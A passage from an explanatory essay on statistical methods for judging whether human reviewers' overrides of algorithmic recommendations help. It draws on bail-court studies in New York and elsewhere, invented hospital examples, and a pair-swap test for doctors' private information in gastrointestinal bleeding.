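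Release may not mean the same thing under every judge, because the stronger judges were much more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. If treatment itself reduces misconduct, some of their advantage comes from the treatment they ordered, and the usual term "skill at prediction" would be misleading. Research that Angelova and colleagues cite found that monetary bail doesn't change a released person's risk of misconduct, but that doesn't settle whether treatment does.

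### What bounds alone would leave open

Without extrapolation, the data fit almost any view of how judges compare with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculated no-assumption bounds by supposing first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. Under these bounds, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

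The override value is just as uncertain. In every 100 cases, the judges released about nine people whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained about ten whom it would have released. The study's figures imply that about 29% of the nine, or 2.5 people, went on to commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the ten detained people could have committed misconduct if released. The override value is therefore between about −2.5 and +7.6 per 100 cases.

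The extrapolated rate of 13.8% implies that only about one of the ten would have committed misconduct, which makes the override value roughly −1.5 per 100 cases. The sign of the result depends on that one estimate of how people in jail would have behaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues also tried a compromise that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumes the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Most of the evidence against the judges therefore comes from comparing them with each other, and the final extrapolation adds little. An organisation whose reviewers all override at similar rates could not rely on such comparisons, because even its most lenient reviewer would leave many outcomes hidden and the line would have to extend far beyond the observed data.

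### Assuming that reviewers choose the riskier cases

Many organisations have no random assignment, but an analyst can still narrow the range by assuming monotone selection. In the hospital example, this means that the patients reviewers kept would have been, on average, at least as likely to deteriorate at home as discharged patients with the same record. This assumption is equivalent to the lower limit of 1 in the lending study, and it puts the hospital's override value between +20 and +160.

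Among the relaxed doctors' discharged patients, 31% deteriorated. If, as assumed, their 50 kept patients were at least that risky, then at least about 156 of their 500 patients would have deteriorated at home. Because of the lottery, the same must hold for the cautious doctors' patients, so the override value is between +31 and +100.

It also assumes much of what the analyst wants to find out. It allows for doctors who choose patients at random but rules out doctors who choose worse than that, like those in the second hospital.

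The bail study suggests that real reviewers can be in that position too. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants whom judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, well below that of the people they released. The standard error on the 14.7% is large enough that chance could explain this, so it is only a warning. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. The number of incidents would still have risen from about 13 to 15 per 100 cases, because more people would have been free. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) investigated the separate question of whether judges in New York City misjudge risk in ways that no private information could explain.

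In child protection, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* relies on a similar assumption for the cases on which experts agree. It compares a model that predicts whether call workers will investigate a report with a model, trained only on investigated cases, that predicts whether the child will later be placed outside the home. Where the workers confidently chose not to investigate, the second model also gave a fairly low probability of placement. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because those low predictions come from investigated cases with similar records, not from outcomes in the cases workers chose not to investigate.

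Monotone selection is easiest to defend for one narrow kind of override. For example, a doctor who keeps patients because of new chest pain is probably not selecting those who would benefit less from staying. The assumption is hard to defend for a whole log, where some overrides may reflect the doctor's patience, spare beds or an alarming case the day before.

### Recording the reason

An organisation can also reduce the missing information by asking reviewers why they overrode the algorithm. The bail court already did some of this. Pretrial officers could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. They could also note aggravating factors. One report in the study describes a homeless defendant whom the officer considered a threat to others, who showed signs of mental illness, and who was already on release for similar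 charges. Angelova and colleagues used data from these notes to find that the weaker judges gave the aggravating factors too little weight.

Recording reasons only for overrides does not narrow the range much. Suppose the hospital's doctors write "frail" on the records of the 120 frail patients they keep. The analyst then knows who was frail among the 200, but still does not know how often frail patients deteriorate at home, because the doctors wrote nothing about the 160 frail patients they discharged.

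Reading case notes afterwards can supply this missing information without changing anybody's routine. If reviewers read the notes of 200 discharged patients chosen at random, they should find about 40 who were frail, of whom about 28 deteriorated. That gives the analyst the 70% rate needed to estimate the override value at 60, with a standard error of about 9 because the sample is small. The hospital already knows the outcomes, so improving the estimate only requires reading more charts.

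Some reasons will always be missing from the notes. Suppose the notes explain 180 of the overrides, for 108 frail and 72 robust patients, and give no reason for the other 20. The recorded facts predict that 90 of the 180 would have deteriorated at home. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of the remaining patients would have too, so the override value is between +50 and +70. This range is far narrower than the lottery or monotone selection gives, but it assumes that the notes contain every fact that mattered for the 180 and that the discharged patients' notes are just as complete.

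A doctor who keeps a patient has a reason to write "frail" in the clinical notes, while one who sends a patient home has little reason to write anything, so the notes would make frailty look rarer among patients sent home than it was. Reasons written after the outcome is known are even less reliable, because a doctor whose patient has deteriorated can easily remember a worry they didn't have at the time. Having reviewers complete a form for every case before the outcome is known avoids both problems, but it adds work for reviewers, who are usually short of time.

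Prescribing software in many hospitals asks doctors for a reason when they dismiss a drug-safety alert, and a pharmacist can later read the chart and judge whether the dismissal was appropriate. The pharmacist judges the decision on the facts in the chart, without observing what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert, so the review doesn't measure the value of the override. The charts of patients whose doctors followed the alert contain no override to judge.

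### Joining the lottery to Λ

The lottery limits what could have happened to the kept patients, and the marginal sensitivity model limits how different they could have been from the discharged ones. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen combine the two by applying the sensitivity model separately to each group the instrument creates, then requiring the results to be consistent across groups.

At Λ = 2, the formula for q implies that between 8 and 31 of the relaxed doctors' 50 kept patients would deteriorate at home. Adding the known 140 gives a total of 148 to 171. The same steps give 121 to 186 for the cautious doctors. Only totals from 148 to 171 are possible for both groups, so the override value across the hospital is between +16 and +62.

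| Λ | Sensitivity model alone | Sensitivity model and lottery together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | No value fits both groups |
| 1.5 | 0 to +50 | +21 to +47 |
| 2 | −10 to +80 | +16 to +62 |
| 3 | −20 to +113 | +10 to +77 |
| No limit | −40 to +160 | 0 to +100 |

Computing the two ranges separately at Λ = 2 and keeping their overlap would give 0 to +80. The joint range is narrower because it applies the sensitivity model to each group of patients first and then requires the two groups to agree. In this log, the joint range stays above zero for any finite Λ because the lottery alone puts the lower end at zero, and a finite Λ implies at least a few of the relaxed doctors' kept patients would have deteriorated.

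Λ has a slightly different meaning in the two columns. In the joint model, it limits how far unrecorded facts could shift a patient's odds of being kept, compared with other patients of the same group of doctors. The relaxed doctors kept 10 of their 360 robust patients, which is odds of 1 to 35, compared with 1 to 9 for all their patients. An analyst who knew this would need a Λ of 3.9, rather than the 3 needed with the original log. The range at 3.9 is +8 to +82, which still excludes zero.

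Random assignment can also set a minimum for Λ, though not a maximum, as the first row of the table shows. The log alone provides no evidence about Λ. If Λ were 1, the discharged patients in each group would be a fair guide to the kept ones, and all 500 would have had about 156 deteriorations in one half and 143 in the other. A lottery should not produce that difference, so some confounding must exist, and in this log any Λ below 1.23 is impossible. The contradiction could also mean that the instrument is invalid, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

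But with 1,000 patients, chance could easily account for these results. The standard error on the lower end of the joint range is about 15 patients, so +10 or +16 is not convincingly above zero, and a gap of 13 deteriorations between the halves is not surprising. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen found in simulations that their test for impossible values of Λ often misses them. In one setting with a yes/no outcome, the test rejected a false Λ of 1 in 41% of runs with 12,000 cases and 71% of runs with 24,000.

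Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment as their real example. They estimated how Medicaid, the public insurance programme, changed the chance of visiting an emergency department over about 18 months among 22,170 adults in the Portland area. In 2008 the state drew names by lottery from a waiting list of low-income uninsured adults, and the winners could apply for Medicaid. Winning did not guarantee coverage, and some people who lost obtained it in other ways.

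Assuming no confounding, Medicaid raised that chance by 15.8 percentage points. The lottery alone was consistent with anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 51. The test rejected a Λ of 1 but not 1.1 or 1.2, which is consistent with a small amount of confounding but does not establish it. With both the lottery and the sensitivity model, the 95% confidence band excluded zero up to a Λ of about 1.6, compared with 1.38 and 1.49 for two standard versions of the sensitivity model without the lottery. That gain is modest for a large and unusually clean lottery, and it may be small partly because the lottery changed coverage for only some participants. A court or hospital whose reviewers override at similar rates would have the same weakness.

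The main results cover two groups, but the method extends to any fixed number of groups, as a court with dozens of judges would need. Λ can also differ between groups or be unlimited in some of them. A hospital could set a low Λ for doctors who mostly override for routine reasons and leave it unlimited for a specialist team that sees decisive facts every day.

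## Can the data prove that reviewers make mistakes, whatever else they know?

Most of the ranges so far include zero because the reviewer might have known something missing from the log. An analyst can also check whether any private knowledge could justify the reviewer's decisions. If none could, some of the decisions were mistakes, and the analyst can conclude this without finding out what the reviewer saw.

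Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when a log can prove that decision makers make mistakes, whatever else they know. In his model, the analyst knows neither how bad a decision maker considers each kind of error nor what private information they have about each case. The model requires only that the decision maker's beliefs be accurate. A judge with accurate beliefs can be wrong about individual defendants, but her risk estimates for defendants with the same record must average to a rate that the data allow. Decisions show a systematic prediction mistake when no admissible preferences and private information could make them consistent with accurate beliefs.

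### From preferences to a threshold

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of a to detaining someone who would have come to court, and a loss of 1 − a to releasing someone who then misses court. If a defendant's risk of missing court is p, the expected loss is p(1 − a) from release and (1 − p)a from detention. Release has the lower expected loss when p is below a, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below the threshold a. That threshold is 50% for a judge who thinks the two errors are equally bad, and 20% for one who thinks a needless detention is a quarter as bad as a missed court date.

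Private information changes the judge's estimate of a person's risk, but it doesn't move the threshold. Everyone she releases therefore has an estimated risk of at most a, and everyone she detains has one of at least a. The same holds for the average of any group. If her beliefs are accurate, those averages are the real rates:

rate in any released group ≤ a ≤ rate that any detained group would have had

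The analyst knows neither a nor the rate on the right, but may be able to put an upper limit on that rate. The judge's decisions are then justifiable only if:

highest rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group

Rambachan also proves the converse, that if the inequality holds, some threshold and some private information would have produced exactly the decisions in the log. An analyst therefore needs to look only for misrankings, which are cases where a released group did worse than a detained group could have done.

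### An invented judge

A judge decides 800 cases. All the defendants are of the same race and age, and half of them have missed court before.

| Recorded history | Released | Released and missed court | Detained | Detained who would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed dates | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | Unknown |
| No earlier missed dates | 300 | 40 (13%) | 100 | At most 30 |

The limit of 30 comes from more lenient judges whose cases were randomly assigned, as in the hospital lottery. They released 98% of the people with no earlier missed dates, and 15.5% of the whole group were released and missed court. Even if the other 2% would all have missed court, the rate for the group is at most 17.5%, or 70 of this judge's 400. The log shows 40 among the people she released, which leaves at most 30 among those she detained.

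She released people whose risk averaged 40%, so her threshold must be at least 40%. She also detained people whose risk averaged at most 30%, so her threshold must be at most 30%, which is a contradiction. What she heard in the courtroom can't explain this, because the averages are for the groups she chose after hearing it. If she had released the 100 detained people with clean histories and jailed 100 of the 300 others, chosen at random, she would have jailed the same number of people and had at least 10 fewer missed dates.

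If the limit had been 50 instead of 30, there would be no misranking, and the same figures would imply that her threshold is between 40% and 50%. She would then consider a needless detention at least two-thirds as bad as a missed date and at most equally bad.

### Why the test needs two restrictions

The argument assumed that earlier missed dates change the judge's prediction but not her view of how bad each error is. Economists call this a preference exclusion restriction. Without it, a threshold of 45% for people with earlier missed dates and 20% for everyone else would explain every decision in the table. If all recorded features can affect preferences, each type of defendant can have its own threshold. Rambachan shows that the decisions are then justifiable whenever the detained people of each type could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

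The argument also depends on the limit that the lenient judges' decisions put on the missing outcomes. Without that limit, all 100 detained people with clean histories might have been certain to miss court, and the judge might have known it. No released group can miss court at a rate above 100%, so an analyst who allows for perfect private information and has no such limit will never find a misranking.

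The original hospital log cannot reveal a misranking because its 1,000 records are identical, so there is only one type of patient, and because, without assumptions, all 200 patients who were kept could have deteriorated if sent home.

Rambachan suggests three grounds for choosing which features may affect preferences. An analyst can follow earlier research, such as studies of medical testing that assume a correct diagnosis is worth the same for every patient. The analyst can also rely on the law, which may forbid a judge from weighing certain things. Or the analyst can repeat the test under several restrictions and report how far they must be loosened before the decisions can be justified. *Revealed Information* (2024) shows which combinations of preferences and prior beliefs would make a judge's bail decisions consistent with her having some information about reoffending. The check requires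 only a finite list of linear inequalities.

### Twenty-five New York judges

New York City suits the test because state law at the time required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Its judges also each handle thousands of cases, which are assigned more or less at random within each courtroom and shift. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe the study in detail in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Rambachan's working paper takes its New York results from a 2021 version of that report, so the two report the same study and are not independent evidence.

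The data start with 1,460,462 arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a pretrial release decision. Rambachan and Ludwig kept white and Black defendants and dropped judges and shifts with too few cases, which left 569,256 cases and 265 judges. They tested the 25 judges with the most cases. These judges decided 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each, and released 73.6% of the defendants. Of those released, 14.6% missed court.

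Checking every type of defendant separately was impossible, because the recorded features produce 134,062 combinations with about four cases each. Rambachan and Ludwig instead worked in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict missed court dates, using defendants whom other judges had released.
2. They sorted the 25 judges' defendants into ten risk groups, or deciles, separately for each combination of features that might affect preferences, such as race and age.
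3. They used the outcomes under the most lenient fifth of judges to limit how many detained defendants in each decile could have missed court.
4. For each judge, they compared released defendants from the riskier five deciles with detained defendants from the safer five.

Grouping defendants into deciles cannot create a false misranking, because a misranking between deciles implies one between the finer types inside them. Grouping can hide real misrankings if the model predicts poorly, and this model predicts moderately well. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who appeared, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 69% of the time.

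The share of judges whose decisions fail the test depends on which features may affect their preferences:

| | None | Race | Race and age | Race and felony charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction for multiple tests | 48% | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| After correction | 24% | 24% | 20% | 32% |

Testing 25 judges at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm if every judge were on the borderline of passing, but twelve to fourteen failed. Five to eight still fail after a correction that holds the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, so five to eight is a cautious minimum. The abstract's "at least 20% of judges" means five of the 25 busiest judges, and the study did not test the other 240.

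The last column has the most failures, even though allowing preferences to depend on more features should make decisions easier to justify. Rambachan and Ludwig rebuild the risk model and the deciles for the felony version, so the columns don't test the same groups, which presumably explains the additional failures.

Their checks of random assignment found almost no relation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded features. The exception was young Black defendants, for whom the overall test rejected random assignment at the 5% level. The individual differences for this group are tiny, and one rejection in eleven such checks is unsurprising.

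### Where the mistakes fall and how many there are

For every judge who failed before correction, the largest misranking involved the two safest or the two riskiest deciles. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six middle deciles, every judge passed. Most of the largest misrankings involved Black defendants (9 of 12 in the version with race and age). A preference for detaining Black defendants cannot explain this, because the test compares defendants only with others of the same race.

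The test has most of its power where predicted risks are furthest apart, so finding no errors among middle-risk defendants is weaker evidence than finding errors at the extremes. Middle-risk defendants differ so little in predicted risk that a judge who ranked them badly would rarely produce a gap large enough to exceed the upper limit.

The judges who failed seem to treat defendants as more alike than they are. Rambachan calculates how many times higher the odds of a missed court date are in one group than in another, as implied by a judge's decisions, and divides that by the true figure. If the true risks are 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who acts as if the risks were 67% and 33% implies odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, a fourfold difference, so her ratio is 4/16, or a quarter. For the New York judges, wherever the data were informative, the whole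 confidence interval for this ratio was below one, meaning they acted as if the gap between the safest and riskiest deciles were smaller than it is. Rambachan thinks inattention to the record could cause this but did not test for it.

Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated the smallest share of a judge's cases that would have to be set aside before the rest became justifiable.

| Judges who failed before correction | Race and age in preferences | Race and felony charge in preferences |
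|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | 6.3% | 11.9% |
| Median | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Highest share | 42.3% | 45.8% |

This is called the share of prediction mistakes, a name that is easy to misread because the calculation removes whole groups of defendants, not single decisions. Removing either group of 400 from the invented judge's 800 cases makes the rest justifiable, so her share is 50%, although most of her decisions in both groups may have been sensible. The New York figures also include judges who fail only before the correction, some of whom may be false alarms.

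Another figure could mislead readers more. Eliminating the median judge's mistakes would be worth as much as a 9.9-point fall in the share of defendants who are released and miss court, or a 12.1-point fall when preferences depend on the felony charge. But only about 10.7% of the 25 judges' defendants were released and missed court (14.6% of the 73.6% released), so a typical judge could not achieve a real fall of 12.1 points. The figure measures a total loss that includes needless detentions, so it should not be read as a forecast of what better predictions would achieve.

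### Other outcomes and the κ limit

The result holds under different assumptions about what judges are supposed to predict. When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, violent arrests and other arrests separately, the corrected share of judges who failed the test was again 20% to 32%. When they studied the decision to set bail conditions instead of the decision to detain, 32% to 52% of judges failed.

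Combining missed dates and new arrests into one outcome gave much higher shares, 64% to 92%. The median share of prediction mistakes rose to 61% with race and age in preferences and to 71% with race and felony charge. Some of these misrankings are in the middle deciles. I̶t̶ is tempting to conclude that judges are even worse at predicting crime, but the law told them to consider only missed dates. A judge who ignored the risk of arrest, as instructed, would look badly mistaken on this measure. (The tables for this outcome also contain an uncorrected failure rate of 98%, which 25 judges cannot produce. The other figures in the same table imply 24 judges, or 96%.)

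The limits on detained defendants' risk rely on random assignment, so Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test with κ, a limit that does not. Like the upper limit in the Australian lending study, κ caps how much riskier detained defendants can be than released ones. In the report, κ = 0 means the two groups have equal risk, but the working paper describes κ as a plain multiple, which would make equal risk κ = 1.

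They tried values of κ from 0 to 10 and report that a large fraction of judges still fail over a range of them. Judges still underreact to risk at κ = 2. At high values, failures can come only from comparisons with very safe groups. If 10% of a released group miss court and the detained group may be ten times riskier, everyone detained might have missed court, so the data can't prove a misranking. If only 2% miss court, the limit is 20%, which a risky released group could easily exceed.

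### What replacing the judges would do

To compare policies using the findings, Rambachan imagines an official who weighs missed court dates against needless detentions. An algorithm releases everyone whose predicted risk is below the official's threshold. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, so the welfare from any policy is known only within a range. Rambachan compares the low end of the algorithm's range with the low end of the judge's.

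| Judges | Cases the algorithm decides | Result against the judge's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | All | Better at most cost ratios, no better or worse at ratios of 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Failed the test | The two safest and two riskiest deciles | Never worse, up to 20% better |
| Passed the test | All | Worse over a range of cost ratios |

The cost ratio is how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. A ratio of 0.3 means releasing people whose risk of missing court is at most 23%, and a ratio of 0.8 raises that limit to 44%. Between these ratios, the algorithm releases about as many people as the judges do, which suggests that the judges and the official want roughly the same thing and that the judges' private information is worth something. Outside that span, the algorithm does better partly because its decisions reflect the official's values, while the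 judges' decisions do not. Telling the judges to be stricter or more lenient might capture some of that gain without replacing anyone. At some cost ratios, giving every case to the algorithm lowers the low end of the range by up to 25%.

The documents summarise this differently. The working paper's abstract concludes that automating the decisions where mistakes occur "weakly dominates" the judges, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. The abstract of the published article, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024), drops "weakly" and attributes the 20% figure to mistakes about "misconduct risk", where the working paper refers to the risk of missing court. The working paper's wording fits its results better, since the gain is zero at some cost ratios and the combined measure of misconduct gives at least 64%. The introduction to the Crime Lab report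 claims more broadly that replacing the judges who make mistakes is never worse, but the report's results support this only for the extreme deciles.

Even the narrow result calls for caution, because comparing the low ends of two ranges doesn't show that one policy is actually better. Each low end may rest on a different guess about the detained defendants. The extreme deciles are also where the same data had already shown the judges' mistakes, so the gain might be smaller on new cases. Rambachan and Ludwig present the comparison as a thought exercise in which judges always follow the tool, but in practice the judges would still decide. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its courts today.

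### Family circumstances

The most serious objection is that facts missing from the log may change the judge's preferences. The test allows unrecorded facts to change her predictions in any way, but not how bad she considers a detention. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of a defendant's family circumstances, which a judge may learn in court but which are not in their data.

Suppose half of the defendants in each group care for small children, and the invented judge can tell each person's risk exactly.

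| Recorded history | Actual risk | Carers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed dates | 70% | 100 released | 100 detained |
| Earlier missed dates | 25% | 100 released | 100 released |
| No earlier missed dates | 30% | 100 released | 100 detained |
| No earlier missed dates | 5% | 100 released | 100 released |

The totals are the same as before. Of the 300 released people with earlier missed dates, 120 miss court, and 30 of the 100 detained people with clean histories would have done so if released. The test rejects this judge even though she has made no mistakes about risk. She has a threshold of 75% for carers, because jailing them also harms their children, and 27% for everyone else.

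Rambachan and Ludwig say that the objection threatens their conclusions if the same circumstances raise both a defendant's risk and the harm done by detention, or lower both. The example suggests that the problem is wider, since the carers are no riskier than the other defendants. It is enough that the judge tolerates more risk from some people for a reason that nobody recorded.

They answer this by repeating the test with different recorded features in the judges' preferences, which changed the results little, and by assuming as little as possible about what else the judges knew. Both points are fair, but neither deals with an unrecorded fact that changes preferences, and they accept that a failure could mean either a prediction mistake or a wrong assumption about preferences. An organisation could do better by recording the disputed fact for a sample of cases and adding it to the features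 that may affect preferences. If the failures then disappeared, the reviewers had been weighing something the analyst had left out.

The result can be read differently if the law lets judges consider only the risk of missing court. A judge who makes allowances for carers would then be breaking the rule even if she predicts perfectly. A failure would show that the judge either misjudged risk or weighed something she was not supposed to, and the data would not show which. Training about risk would help only in the first case.

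### From predictions to overrides

The New York study has no logged overrides because Rambachan and Ludwig built their risk model years after the judges made their decisions. The study instead tests whether those decisions departed from the model's predictions in ways that nothing could justify.

According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design organisation, the judges' court packets from 2003 to 2019 included a sheet recommending for or against release without bail. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency based the recommendation on the defendant's criminal history and on interviews about ties to the community. Rambachan and Ludwig do not list this recommendation among their features. Some of what they count as the judges' mistakes may therefore have come from following the recommendation when overriding it would have been better.

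An organisation with an override log can run the same test without building a new model, since Rambachan notes that an existing risk score can define the groups. In the hospital with a severity score, doctors discharged 200 patients with high scores, of whom 90% deteriorated, and kept 150 patients with low scores. At Λ = 2, at most 20% of those 150 would have deteriorated at home, so the doctors misranked the two groups. The same conclusion holds for any Λ below 9. If the doctors' only aim was to keep the patients who would deteriorate at home, and the score affects nothing but that prediction, they made systematic mistakes.

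Yet the overrides in this hospital prevented more deteriorations than they caused for any Λ below 3. The two findings are compatible because the algorithm recommended discharge for everybody. Much of the doctors' error lay in the 200 patients with high scores whom they sent home as advised, and those cases don't count towards the override value. Proof of a mistake is therefore not proof that overrides did harm, and here it would be a reason to override more often. (The verdict would also change if patients with high scores deteriorated just as often in hospital, since keeping them would then achieve nothing. Rambachan extends the model to decisions that affect the outcome.)

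Passing the test is weak evidence too. In the hospital where overrides prevented nothing, the doctors kept patients with a 20% risk and discharged patients whose risk averaged 30%, so they misranked patients. Nobody can tell this from the log. Even with random assignment to relaxed or cautious doctors, the data show only that the kept patients' risk was at most 60%, so the doctors pass.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) gives an example of a log that cannot show whether the adviser or the decision maker knew more. In bail terms, suppose both favour release when a defendant is more likely than not to appear. In a third of cases both favour detention. In another third the adviser recommends release and the judge detains, and in the last third both favour release and 80% of the defendants appear. The log would be the same whether the adviser knew more and 80% of the people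 detained against its advice would have appeared, or the judge knew more and only 40% would have. Every one of those overrides was a mistake in the first scenario and correct in the second.

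## Can the data show that reviewers know something the log does not?

A reviewer who has been shown to rank cases wrongly may still have known things that are missing from the log. If she didn't, the simple comparison is sound and an analyst needs no range. An analyst can test for such knowledge without identifying it, for example by checking whether doctors can tell apart patients whose records are the same. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this idea.

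### Swapping judgments within pairs

Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor predicts that one of them is bleeding internally and the other is not. If she relied only on the record, plus guesswork unrelated to the patients' condition, she was just as likely to make the two predictions the other way round. Swapping them should make her no less accurate on average. If she noticed something real, a swap will usually add errors. The test has five steps:

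1. Pair up cases whose records are identical or as close as possible, using each case at most once.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual judgments.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two judgments if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the original, settling ties with a coin toss. This share is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that an expert with no private information would do so well by luck.

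In this invented example, a doctor predicts which of 12 patients a scan will show to be bleeding.

| Pair with identical records | Who was bleeding | Who she predicted was bleeding | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First patient | First patient | Two more errors |
| 2 | First patient | First patient | Two more errors |
| 3 | Second patient | Second patient | Two more errors |
| 4 | First patient | Second patient | Two fewer errors |
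| 5 | First patient | Both | None |
| 6 | Neither | First patient | None |

She was right about 8 of the 12. Only the first four pairs matter, because in the other two a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged. Tossing a coin for each of the four gives 16 equally likely results. One, a swap in pair 4 alone, has fewer errors than her predictions, and four, including no swaps, tie with them. Counting half of the ties gives a p-value of 3/16, or 19%, so she could easily have been lucky. If she had also been right about pair 4, no result would have had fewer errors and only one would have tied, for a p-value of 3%.

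With yes/no data, the test counts the informative pairs that the expert got right and those she got wrong. A swap in an informative pair either adds one missed bleed and one false alarm or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how bad an analyst considers each error to be. The analyst also doesn't need to model how the expert thinks or choose an algorithm to compare her with.

### Bleeding patients in three emergency departments

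Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals in one US health system between 2014 and 2018. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, haemoglobin and other characteristics, and suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out some things a doctor may learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

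The study treats a decision to hospitalise a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which means an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The researchers matched patients in pairs on the nine inputs to the score. In the table, the doctors got a pair right if they hospitalised the patient who had the bad outcome and sent the other one home.

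| Pairs tested | Doctors right | Doctors wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Below 0.001 |

The records matched exactly in every pair except 265 in the last row. On this evidence, no algorithm trained on the nine inputs could fully reproduce what the doctors knew. Only 70 of the 1,808 pairs were informative, partly because the doctors hospitalised 86% of patients and so made the same decision for both members of most pairs.

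### Better informed but less accurate

The same doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, compared with 60% for a rule that hospitalises everybody who scores above 1. That rule would have admitted fewer people than the doctors did (80%) and still caught 98% of the bad outcomes, against the doctors' 99%. Raising the cutoff to 7 would increase accuracy to 79% but send home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

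The two findings are compatible because the doctors' errors came mostly from caution. They hospitalised 86% of patients when about 42% had a bad outcome. But among patients with the same record, the few they sent home were safer. Overall accuracy depends on how cautious the doctors are and how well they use the recorded facts, while the swap test compares only patients with the same record.

In the paper's simulation, the outcome is the sum of a recorded factor, a hidden factor and some noise. The expert sees both factors but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds noise of her own. Her average squared error is 2.67, twice the 1.33 of an algorithm that sees only the recorded factor. The best possible rescaling of her predictions lowers her error only to 1.92. With 1,000 cases, the test still detected her private information in 94 of 100 runs. The bail judges who did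 worse than the algorithm may also have had useful information.

Passing the test therefore does not show whether overrides help. If ward infections had caused 110 of the hospital's 200 kept patients to deteriorate instead of 40, the doctors would have known just as much about frailty, but the override value would have been −10.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues assume that the expert's judgment does not affect the outcome, and they list this as an important limitation. The limitation is severe for overrides because they are meant to change outcomes.

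The invented hospital shows how badly the test can go wrong. Suppose an analyst treats each decision to keep a patient as a prediction of deterioration, and pairs the 200 kept patients with 200 of those sent home. All the records are identical, so the matching is perfect. Deterioration rates were 20% among kept patients and 30% among the others, which gives these expected counts:

- doctors right (the kept patient deteriorated, the other did not): 200 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 28
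- doctors wrong (the reverse): 200 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 48

The doctors seem to do worse than chance because keeping patients in hospital prevented the deteriorations that would have proved the doctors right. Half of the kept patients would have deteriorated at home. With those outcomes, the counts would be 70 right and 30 wrong, which is very strong evidence of private information.

The other hospital with the same log also produces counts of 28 and 48, and there they are accurate because the hospital stay changed nothing. Those doctors sorted patients by something related to risk, but in the wrong direction. The test can detect only judgments that reduce errors, so it misses information that reviewers use backwards.

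In the emergency departments, the bias may favour the doctors. An urgent procedure counts as a bad outcome, and only patients in hospital can have one, so admission itself makes a recorded bad outcome more likely. The study notes that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency doctor, normally decides on the procedure, and that the data include patients who were sent home and later returned to hospital. These points reduce the problem but do not remove it. Some admitted patients may have had procedures for bleeding that would have stopped at home, and patients who returned to a hospital outside the system count as safely discharged. Both errors make the doctors look better informed than they were, and a small p-value does not rule them out.

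The paper has no formal correction. An analyst can sometimes choose an outcome that the decision cannot affect, such as what a scan shows. Alternatively, random assignment of reviewers can rule out a Λ of 1 if it is done on a large enough scale.

### Too few pairs, or badly matched ones

A test that detects nothing is weak evidence that reviewers know nothing beyond the log. In another simulation, the two cases in every pair had different outcomes, so all the pairs were informative. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who judged 60% of the pairs correctly. With 200 cases and 25 pairs, she had to judge 75% correctly to have the same chance of being detected. If fewer than one pair in twenty is informative, as in the emergency departments, an organisation needs thousands of cases to get 150 informative pairs.

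Loose matching mostly causes the opposite error. Suppose a doctor admits whichever patient has the lower blood pressure, which is in the record. If the analyst pairs patients whose blood pressures differ, her use of a recorded fact will look like private knowledge. At the usual 5% level, the paper's guarantee limits the rate of false alarms to about

5% + 1 − (1 − ε)^L

where L is the number of pairs and ε is the largest gap between any pair's true chance of a swap and one half. An ε of just 0.01 with 100 pairs allows false alarms 68% of the time. When the researchers simulated 500 cases with three recorded features and an expert who had no private information, pairing up every case produced a false alarm in all 50 runs. Loose matching could also hide real knowledge if the expert misreads the recorded facts, because swaps would then correct some of her errors.

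### Groups that no model can split

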